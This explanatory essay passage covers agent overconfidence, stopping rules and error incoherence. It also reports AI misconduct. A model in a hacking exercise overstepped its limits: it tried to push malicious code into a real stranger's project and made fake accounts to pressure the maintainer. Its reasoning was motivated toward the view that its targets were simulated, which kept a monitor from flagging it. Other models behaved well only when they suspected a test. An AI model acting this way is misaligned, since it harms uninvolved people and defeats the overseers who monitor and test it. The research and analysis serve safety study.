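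All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work started than after it was finished, although they had less information. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix draws attention away from how hard the task is. For one task, the agent that estimated in advance gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the right setting without outside documentation. The agent that saw the fix, which was wrong, thought the logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance.

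Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped. One fix added a field to a list of data that a program should fetch. An ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct, but a bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would leave the field out, and gave it 25%. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones. For Gemini and Claude, they seemed to lower confidence more on wrong fixes than on right ones, though the evidence is weak. For GPT, they lowered confidence about equally on both, so a simple statistical correction would have done better at no extra cost.

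Consulting a different company's model may not help much either. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Nearly all of these predictions were that the task would succeed.

### Guessing

On factual questions, a model declines by saying it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. By the attempt rule, a model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so *L* and the threshold are both zero, and a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such tests have encouraged developers to build models that attempt every question.

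The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't get right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By early December, the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Leading models can evidently learn to decline, and some do so far more than others.

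A more knowledgeable model doesn't always guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had the best net score, 67. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

However, a model can have a high hallucination rate without being overconfident. If a perfectly calibrated model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it should answer them all. It will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of about 20, compared with 0 if it declined them all. But its hallucination rate will be 100%, because it answered wrongly instead of declining on every question it didn't get right. The net score is a better measure of whether a model's guesses were worthwhile, but even that is too lenient for an agent whose wrong answers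 do more harm than its right answers do good.

### Can better information or training help?

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on science problems for which researchers had already built specialised models. Each agent had to decide whether to use the specialised model and, if so, how to run it. The main tests used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 432 combinations of settings, each run five times on each of four problems. The agents were overconfident on average when asked to predict their scores. Giving them more information, especially a full recipe for the task, reduced their overconfidence, but reasoning had almost no effect on it.

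One problem, a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, was a trap because the specialist model provided for it, AstroSage, was out of date. The agent's own language model could answer about 97% of the questions correctly by itself, while AstroSage could answer only 67%. The agents still used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. They were overconfident in their tool rather than in themselves, and should have declined to use it.

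Asking agents to verify their work did little. Even under the strictest instructions, only 22% of runs compared the answer with a reference, up from 19% with no instructions. About three quarters checked only that the answer was in the right format. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current answer, the share of runs that made a real comparison roughly tripled and overconfidence fell sharply. Few users could supply such a tool, since it needs the correct answers, but the result suggests that agents may fail to check partly because they have no convenient way to do so.

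Developers can also train an agent to estimate its chances. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small Qwen model state a confidence *c* at every step of a task and rewarded it with

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the whole attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best policy under this reward is to be honest. If the true chance is 30%, saying 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and saying 0.9 earns only 0.43.

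In a text simulation of household chores, the training cut the agent's average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara also rewarded the agent for not sticking to extreme estimates. The agent succeeded at the chores about as often as before. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which chores it was likely to fail, so it could have passed them to a person. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same chore. Such estimates can help an agent decide whether to start a chore, but are less useful for deciding when to give up.

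An agent's confidence should at least predict failure better than the number of steps it has taken, which is already a fair predictor because long attempts are often failing. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the stated confidence of four models didn't consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole attempts also hid overconfidence that appeared only near the end.

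Lin and colleagues also show that well-calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to determine an agent's chance of finishing a task. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If the errors always occur together, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two errors ever occur in the same attempt, it succeeds 50% of the time. Agents build on their own earlier work, so their errors are rarely independent.

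### When to stop trying

After each failed try, an agent has to decide whether to try again. Let *V* be the value of success, *c* the value of the resources each try uses, and *p* the probability that the next try succeeds. One more try is worth *pV* − *c* on average, so the agent should continue while *pV* > *c*, using its current estimate of *p*. The resources it has already used shouldn't affect the decision, because stopping won't recover them.

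Suppose an agent can try repeatedly for a $10 prize, each try costs $1, and the agent believes each try has a 30% chance of success. It expects to gain $3 − $1 = $2 from another try. If it never changes its belief, it will still expect to gain $2 after a thousand failures, so it will continue until it succeeds. It thinks this is a good deal because it expects to need only about three tries. But if the true chance is 2%, it will need 1/0.02 = 50 tries on average and pay $50 for a $10 prize.

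Another agent starts with the same 30% estimate but learns from failure. A standard way to represent this is a Beta(3, 7) belief, which works as if the agent had already seen three successes and seven failures. After *n* more failures, its estimate is 3/(10 + *n*), and it continues while

10 × 3/(10 + *n*) > 1,

which is true until *n* reaches 20. It therefore stops after 20 failures. If the true chance is 2%, it makes 16.6 tries on average, has a 33% chance of winning the prize, and ends up with an average loss of 13.3. That is still a bad result, but the stubborn agent loses 40.

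How firmly the agent holds its belief matters as much as the belief itself. If it started from Beta(30, 70), it would also estimate a 30% chance of success at first, but it would give up only after 200 failures. Asking an agent for its chance of success would not distinguish these two beliefs. GPT-4.1's estimates barely moved over nine contracts, as they would for an agent with a very firm belief.

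### Loops, overthinking and runaway accumulation

Real agents break the stopping rule both by searching too long and by stopping too soon. In *SimulCost* (2026), a test in which agents tune physics simulations and are told that they pay for every attempt, experts who read the agents' records found that some reached a good enough result and then kept looking for the best one. Other agents chose needlessly fine settings, which made each simulation expensive, or changed settings at random without learning from the results. Some accepted the first result that passed the main check and missed a cheaper solution.

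Agents also commonly waste effort through repetition. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, studied agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Some kept sending nearly the same query after it had failed, while better agents changed their approach. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had two hours to speed up the software that runs a language model. Of 180 runs, 63 gave no valid result, and in most of those the agent had committed to one kind of server software and never seriously backtracked.

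An agent can also fail to stop thinking. *HarnessBank* (2026) presents a system that automatically repairs the software around an agent. In four of six kinds of task, the main failure was runaway reasoning, in which the model used up its allowance on thinking and returned nothing. On programming tasks, the repair was to turn reasoning off only after a runaway had occurred. This worked better than raising the allowance sixteenfold or turning reasoning off altogether.

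The most extreme waste comes from very simple tests. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep two randomly drifting quantities near a target of 100 for 100 steps. At each step the model could add to either quantity for a small reward. If a quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of that distance. The right policy is to add to a quantity when it is low and otherwise do nothing. Both models managed this when there was only one quantity to control.

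When the models had two quantities to manage, they sometimes kept increasing one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started sensibly, then began adding to the second quantity when it was already too high. It added 15, then 20, then 25, and the additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, until they reached 325 by the 99th step. The quantity was then 10,984 above its target. Under the test's scoring, that step earned 325 points and lost 109,840 for exceeding the target.

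In another test, the models divided ten units per step between two goals, with diminishing returns on each. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but gave everything to one goal from the eleventh step on, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The scoring formula implies that an even split would have earned about a third more, before counting the penalty for imbalance. The models did better when told to balance the goals, but still sometimes failed.

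Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models resemble the runaway optimisers of classic arguments about AI risk. They also suggest a more mundane explanation, that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. The run that ended at 325 fits this explanation well, because a text predictor can easily continue a sequence that rises by five each time. Under either explanation, the models persisted while the feedback showed enormous losses. The models were weak even for 2025, each had only ten runs per test, and some runs went well from start to finish. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose examples to illustrate the failures and didn't report how often they occurred.

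### Paying more for less

Agents that spend more money and time don't reliably get better results. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, agents with less information cost more, ran for longer and scored worse. With more time, the small and medium Qwen models finished more runs but scored lower on average. The extra time may have let agents continue with a wrong approach until they had something to submit. The largest model did better with more time.

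Sometimes an agent wastes time doing a job itself when a competent agent would use a simpler tool that does it better. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes an experiment in which language models searched for the best value of mathematical functions by proposing candidates themselves. Each run took 12 to 30 minutes, while the standard algorithms took seconds and gave better results. In 22 of 180 runs, the language model's search stopped making progress.

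Newer models don't necessarily spend less for the same result. In one scenario of *InferenceBench*, each unit of speedup cost $58.88 with Claude Opus 4.7, $2.43 with its predecessor Opus 4.6, and $0.53 with GPT-5.2. A high figure can mean that an agent spent a lot or that it achieved very little, and some agents had no valid result in other scenarios, so this isn't a general ranking. But agents with similar scores can spend very different amounts. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63, and wrote about a third as much text.

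### When does waste increase an agent's demand for resources?

An agent with a fixed amount of work needs twice the resources if it is half as efficient. For example, sorting 1,000 documents takes $100 of computing at ten documents per dollar, and $200 at five.

This is true only while the job is worth doing. Suppose sorting all the documents is worth $150 and sorting only some of them is worth nothing. The efficient agent should do the job for $100, and the inefficient one, which would need $200, should decline. But if the inefficient agent thinks it is efficient, it will start. After spending $100, it has sorted 500 documents. If it now works out its true speed, it sees that finishing will cost another $100. Under the stopping rule, it should continue, because the finished job is worth $150. Starting was its only mistake, but it ends up spending $200 on a job worth $150.

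When an agent's goal is open-ended, inefficiency can instead reduce its reason to acquire resources. An agent trying to make money has reason to acquire as much computing as it can if each dollar spent on computing earns $3, but no reason to acquire any if each dollar earns 50 cents and the agent knows this.

An agent that seeks certainty can also demand many resources, like Bostrom's agent that keeps verifying its count of paperclips. Suppose an agent aims for at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error. If each independent check misses 10% of errors, it needs six checks, since 0.1⁶ is one in a million. If each check misses half, it needs 20. The less competent agent therefore seeks over three times as many resources, but only if it knows how poor its checks are. If it wrongly believes that they miss only 10% of errors, it will stop after six, with a 1.6% chance of missing an error.

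## How can one tell a mistake from a bad goal?

An agent that stops checking its work too soon may believe it has caught all the errors, or it may not much care about the ones it missed. The unchecked work looks the same either way. But telling the agent its true error rate would help in the first case and might make no difference in the second, so anyone trying to fix the problem has to find out which case they have.

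### One act, many explanations

An agent's choice depends on both its beliefs and its values, but an observer sees only the choice. Suppose two agents both delete the photographer's folder. The *mistaken* agent has the values used earlier, so deleting copies is worth 1 and deleting originals is worth −100, but it is 99.9% sure that the folder holds copies. The *indifferent* agent is 95% sure, which is the right figure for such folders, but it values deleting copies at 1.05 and deleting originals at only −2. Deletion has about the same expected value for both agents, 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.90 for the mistaken one and 0.95 × 1.05 − 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.90 for the indifferent one.

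This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability an agent gives to a state *s* of the world, and U(*a*, *s*) the value it places on taking action *a* in that state. Then for any other set of beliefs *q* that treats the same states as possible,

Σ *p*(*s*) U(*a*, *s*) = Σ *q*(*s*) [ *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) ] U(*a*, *s*).

The right-hand side describes an agent with different beliefs, and with values rescaled to offset the difference. The two agents rate every action identically, so as long as their beliefs stay fixed, no observer can tell them apart by their choices alone.

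The two agents need different remedies, though. Telling the mistaken agent that one backup folder in 20 holds originals would stop it, because it would then value deletion at −4.05. The indifferent agent already has this information and deletes anyway. Stopping it would require taking away its delete command or changing its values, probably through more training.

### When the skills carry over and the goal doesn't

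An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its developers rewarded exactly the right thing. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

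If the agents had started falling into pits in the new setting, that would have been a failure of capability. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the skills carry over to the new setting but the intended goal doesn't. Running to the right had earned as much reward in training as seeking the coin, so training favoured neither goal. The natural remedy is to move the coin around during training, since more practice at jumping would make the agent faster without correcting its goal.

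Even here, the agent might instead want the coin and firmly believe that coins are always at the end of the level. That is hard to believe when the coin is visible on the screen, but a small network trained on one game may not have a belief about coins that is separate from its habit of running right.

### Changing the belief

The way to separate the explanations is to change what the agent believes, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the harmful act stops.

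If the agent stops once its false belief is corrected, that belief was part of the cause, but the agent's goal may still be bad. Both agents would leave the folder alone if they knew for certain that it held originals, since even the indifferent agent would lose 2 by deleting it. A tester could tell them apart by gradually lowering their confidence that the folder held copies. The mistaken agent would stop deleting once it was less than about 99% sure, and the indifferent agent only once it was less than about 66% sure.

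If the agent still acts the same way after reading the new information, it may want the result enough to accept the harm, or it may be acting from a habit that its beliefs don't affect. It may also not have believed the information, which a tester can show to the agent but can't make it believe.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and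 organisations.

In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and it made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic still judged the behaviour severe, as Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

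In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning characters invented by the exercise's designers. If it believed that, the attack might have been a mistake about who was real. In AISI's own report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a version of the belief test to find out.

On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the run with the worst attack, stopped it just before the model submitted the malicious code, and edited the model's summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for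 up to 50 turns, while another AI model, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to its commands. Separately, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope.

With about four or more edits, the model more often than not told the researchers that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the attack rate was no lower with more edits, and with all 16 in place the model continued preparing or carrying out the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in three out of 25.

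### What the replays rule out

The replays make it very unlikely that the model attacked only because it didn't know the maintainer was real, since supplying that information should then have lowered the attack rate. A random slip is also a poor explanation, because the model attacked in all 25 replays with all 16 edits. If the true attack rate under those conditions were below about 89%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. However, all the replays start from one moment in one run, so they are weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

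The replays don't rule out disbelief. In at least one, the model noticed that statements in its summary contradicted one another and had to decide which to trust. Järviniemi and colleagues also reran the questions about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 edits. As the model worked, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. The edits may therefore have changed its belief at the start, but not for long enough to affect how it acted. Another complication is that everything in the replays really was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right.

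The three attacks out of 25 show that the model could take in a line of its summary and stop, so it wasn't acting from a habit that nothing could interrupt. But the line was an order rather than a statement of fact, and an obedient agent would probably stop if told not to attack a character in a game, even while sure that the character was fictional. So the order may have worked without changing any belief about the maintainer. It would also have worked on an agent that knew the maintainer was real and didn't mind harming people unless someone forbade it.

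The gap between the model's answers and its actions resembles the lapses described earlier, in which a model walked into a wall that it could correctly report. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. If a model's answers change with the wording of the question, it is risky to treat any one of them as what the model believes.

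### A mistake with a motive

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaged in *motivated reasoning*, in which an agent arrives at a conclusion because the conclusion would let it carry on. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they included in the comparison. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which supposedly showed that the maintainer was an AI. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The model also argued that the project suited the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. (Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.)

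Two patterns suggest that the bad arguments were motivated. They all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite one. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

A strong expectation could also produce errors in one direction. Hacking exercises are usually simulated, and a model that has learned this from training might dismiss contrary evidence, much as the photographer's agent would dismiss a hint that a backup folder held originals. This explains the model's initial confidence fairly well. It doesn't explain as well why the model became more convinced as it worked, despite finding no new evidence, or why related models, which presumably had similar training, argued better.

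If the motive was real, the goal caused the false belief, so the attack could be both a mistake and the product of a bad goal. Giving the agent more facts, as one would to correct an ordinary mistake, wouldn't help much either, because it would explain away the inconvenient ones. Järviniemi and colleagues think the goal was probably to complete the assigned task, not to hurt anyone. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

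In other cases, people supplied the false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after they were wrongly told in the exercise that they were in a simulation without internet access. No motive is needed to explain why they believed this, at least at first. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning there too.

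### Failing to attack and declining to attack

A low rate of harm can also have more than one cause. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an outsider who might be a tempting target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none. The last two had similar rates, but when Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly referred to harm or the limits of the exercise. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so it might well attack if doing so were easier.

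Newer models may also hold back because they recognise the test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. In the belief test, a model may therefore stop because the tester has accidentally given it a second new belief, that someone is watching.

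In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure intention and success separately. They gave ten models 492 risky tasks on a virtual computer, such as handling a phishing email or following a user's request to run a dangerous command. They used a set of rules to check the computer's state for the risky result, and a language model to judge from each agent's reasoning and actions whether it had intended that result. On average, the agents showed risky intentions in 84.93% of runs and completed the risky result in 59.64%.

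Yang and colleagues write that 64.59% of the agents with a risky intention failed to complete it, but this is inconsistent with their own totals. Agents had a risky intention in 84.93% of runs, and only 40.36% of runs ended without the risky result. Even if the agent had a risky intention in all of the runs without that result, the failure rate would be only 40.36/84.93 ≈ 48%. The published figure may instead be the share of runs without the risky result in which the agent had intended it. In that case, about 31% of the agents with a risky intention failed, which is still a substantial share.

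The gap varied by task. It was largest for harmful social media posts, where intention averaged 87.7% and completion 21.5%. With misleading text on the screen, the two were almost equal, at 89.8% and 88.9%. Some agents also did harm they hadn't intended. They often tried to close a pop-up advertisement, missed the small "X" and clicked on the advertisement instead. This is a clear case of a mistake, because the agent was trying to avoid the advertisement.

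However, "intention" is too broad a term here. Yang and colleagues report that agents rarely recognised well-disguised phishing emails as suspicious, yet the judge found a risky intention in 95.8% of the phishing-email runs. An agent that mistakes a phishing email for a real one intends only to open an attachment. The benchmark therefore shows whether an agent tried a risky action and whether it succeeded, but not whether an agent that tried held a false belief or knew the risk and ignored it.

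The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and were old by late 2026. Each had only 15 steps per task, and the researchers favored tasks that often triggered the risk. Current agents are far better at using computers, so they probably miss fewer buttons, but these results don't show whether their intentions have improved.

### Other kinds of evidence

Repeating a task shows whether an error is a fluke. If an agent deletes the backup folder of photographs in one run out of 50, it probably has neither a stable false belief nor a stable bad goal. If it deletes the folder every time, it could have either, because it would do so whether it firmly believed that backup folders hold copies or didn't care about the photographs.

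Reasoning written during the task is more informative, since it can reveal a belief before anyone has asked about it. But it can be incomplete. Among the replays in which models attacked, the share where the reasoning considered harm to real people at all ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. It can also be inconsistent. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 concluded in capital letters at one point that a website "IS REAL GITHUB" and at another that it was "NOT REAL GITHUB". (GitHub is a site where programmers share code.)

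Worse, a model may produce its reasoning to justify the action. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on such reasoning. They say they couldn't have understood the incident they studied without it, though it is unclear how to verify it.

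An agent's explanation after the event is even weaker evidence. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data wrote its apology for an angry customer, and a model being questioned is likewise doing a different task from the one in which it caused the harm. Its answers are most useful as claims to check. If an agent says it deleted a folder because of the folder's name, a tester can rename the folder and run the task again.

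That is the belief test again, and the other evidence is perhaps most useful for suggesting which belief to change. Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about how they will grade it, to see whether it is seeking a high score. Probes of internal activations might eventually show whether an edit has changed a belief, which would help with the problem of disbelief.

Some precautions don't require knowing whether a model made a mistake or had a bad goal. For example, AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Without a connection, a model can't attack a stranger's project, whether it thinks the stranger is a character in a game or knows the stranger is real.

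## Do failures become more random or more systematic as models improve?

With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays, a highly systematic failure. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that advanced AI is more likely to fail through incoherent behavior. He proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which smarter entities behave less coherently. Humans, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they undermine their own plans all the time. Arguments about AI catastrophe usually assume instead that a more intelligent system will pursue its goals more consistently.

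To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein had 11 researchers rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were mostly ranked as less coherent.

The rankers agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the instructions explained it in three ways, as how well a single fixed goal accounts for what an entity does, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A mousetrap is very coherent in the first sense because catching mice accounts for everything it does. No single goal accounts for a cat's behaviour, since it hunts, sleeps, looks for warm places and avoids the dog, but that doesn't make the cat incoherent in the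 other two senses. Someone who joins a gym every year and gives up a month later is closer to that. If the rankers mostly had the first sense in mind, the survey shows only that smarter entities have more complicated goals, which is neither surprising nor very reassuring.

### Variance as a share of error

Sohl-Dickstein then joined a team that replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into squared bias and variance, the same split that explains how take-the-best can beat regression. With take-the-best, the variance came from learning on different samples. Here the model stays fixed, and the variance comes from running it many times on the same task. Their measure is

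error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with each part added up over all the tasks. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time. A score of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction at all.

The measure takes a simple form when a run can only pass or fail. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and let *p* be the chance of failure. The average result is *p*, so the squared bias is *p*². The variance of a yes-or-no result is *p*(1 − *p*). Together they add up to *p*, so for a single task

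error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*.

An agent that always fails the same 10 tasks out of 100 and always passes the rest has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent with a 10% chance of failing each task fails just as often on average, but its error-incoherence is 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents. But the photographer's agent would also score 0 if it deleted the backup folder every time, even though its error comes from a false belief rather than a bad goal.

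For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a probability-based version of the split. A run's error is −log of the probability it gives to the right answer. The bias part is the error of the model's average answer (a geometric average, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1), and the variance part is how far the runs typically are from that average. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 90% in one run and 10% in the next. Its average answer is 50%, so the bias part is 0.69 and the variance part is 0.51. A model that gives the right answer 30% in both runs has the same total error, 1.20, but all of it is bias.

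### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (a test called GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repaired real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times.

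Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. Its share also grew with the number of actions in the software task. Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same incoherence at a given length of reasoning, although the larger ones got more answers right. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

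Models reason longer about harder questions, though, so the length may only reflect the difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were still much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

This removes the difference in difficulty between questions, but another property of the questions could still produce the result. A short argument might make only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments could support several. Long runs would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. With 30 runs per question, each half contains only about 15, so a finer comparison would have little data.

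By contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models used the extra room to backtrack and correct themselves. Long reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make models incoherent by itself, but an unusually long run may be a sign that the model is confused.

It might seem obvious that long tasks produce more random failures, because small slips accumulate. But a steady error accumulates faster. Suppose each step of a task adds an error with an average of *b* and a variance of *s*², and that the steps are independent. After *n* steps the bias is *nb*, so the squared bias is *n*²*b*², while the variance is only *ns*². This gives

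error-incoherence = *ns*² / (*n*²*b*² + *ns*²) = *s*² / (*nb*² + *s*²),

which falls as the task gets longer. With *b* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, it is 0.99 after one step, 0.5 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

So incoherence can rise with length only if errors do more than add up. Agents may notice a steady drift and correct it, or a small early difference may send two runs in completely different directions. In Vending-Bench, for example, one misread delivery date ruined a run by a model that made money on average. If most long tasks go wrong this way, Hägele and colleagues' finding should hold for longer tasks than they tested. It would not hold for a task in which an agent has a slight preference that nothing corrects.

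### Does scale help?

The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Larger models did better on both kinds of question, and their bias fell at a similar rate on each. But their variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

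Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. The goal was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

where *b* is now the lowest point and *A* sets the shape of the bowl, which curved 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. A standard algorithm walked down many such paths, and the researchers trained networks of different sizes to predict its next step. They then let each network take its own steps from a new starting point. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

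However, every path in the training data led to the right place, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. When a small network consistently stopped short of the bottom, it did so because it couldn't go further, not because it had learned a different goal. The test shows that aim can improve faster than reliability when all the training paths are correct, but it didn't include training on incorrect ones.

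### A small error can be very incoherent

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while a model improves in every other respect. Compare two imaginary models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Model B is nine times as incoherent as Model A, but it has one hundredth of the error and about one eleventh of the variance. It would be the better choice to run a power station, and the more predictable one. Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur, which is a reasonable thing to study. But the word "incoherent" suggests an agent that can't keep to a plan, and Model B may keep to its plans almost perfectly.

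The share does matter for choosing a remedy. Averaging the answers from *E* independent runs divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten runs would cut Model A's error by 9%, from 0.1 to 0.091, and Model B's by 81%, from 0.001 to 0.00019. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini on the science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, and the bias didn't change.

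Deleting a folder can't be repeated and averaged, but an agent could first ask ten separate runs whether to delete it and go ahead only if they all agree. That would stop nearly all random slips. It wouldn't help the photographer, because ten runs with the same false belief would all choose to delete the folder.

### Can these tests detect a hidden goal?

The tests need tasks with a known right answer, because they measure bias as the distance from that answer. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and pursues a goal of its own the rest of the time. Its bias on a benchmark would be close to zero, and any errors it made would probably look like ordinary slips, so it would resemble Model B. It would show a large bias, by consistently producing an outcome nobody wanted, only in situations where it acted on its goal, and a tester may never see those. Hägele and colleagues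 accept that their need for well-defined targets limits what they can say about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

They also have a general argument for expecting incoherence. A language model produces text by moving from one internal state to the next, and almost none of the possible ways of doing this amount to pursuing a fixed goal. But almost none of them amount to writing grammatical English either, and training reliably produces models that do. Developers are also putting enormous effort into agents that can stay on course through long tasks. Defenders of the argument can answer that this effort is aimed at reducing total error and does not determine whether bias or variance will shrink faster. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect bias to shrink faster.

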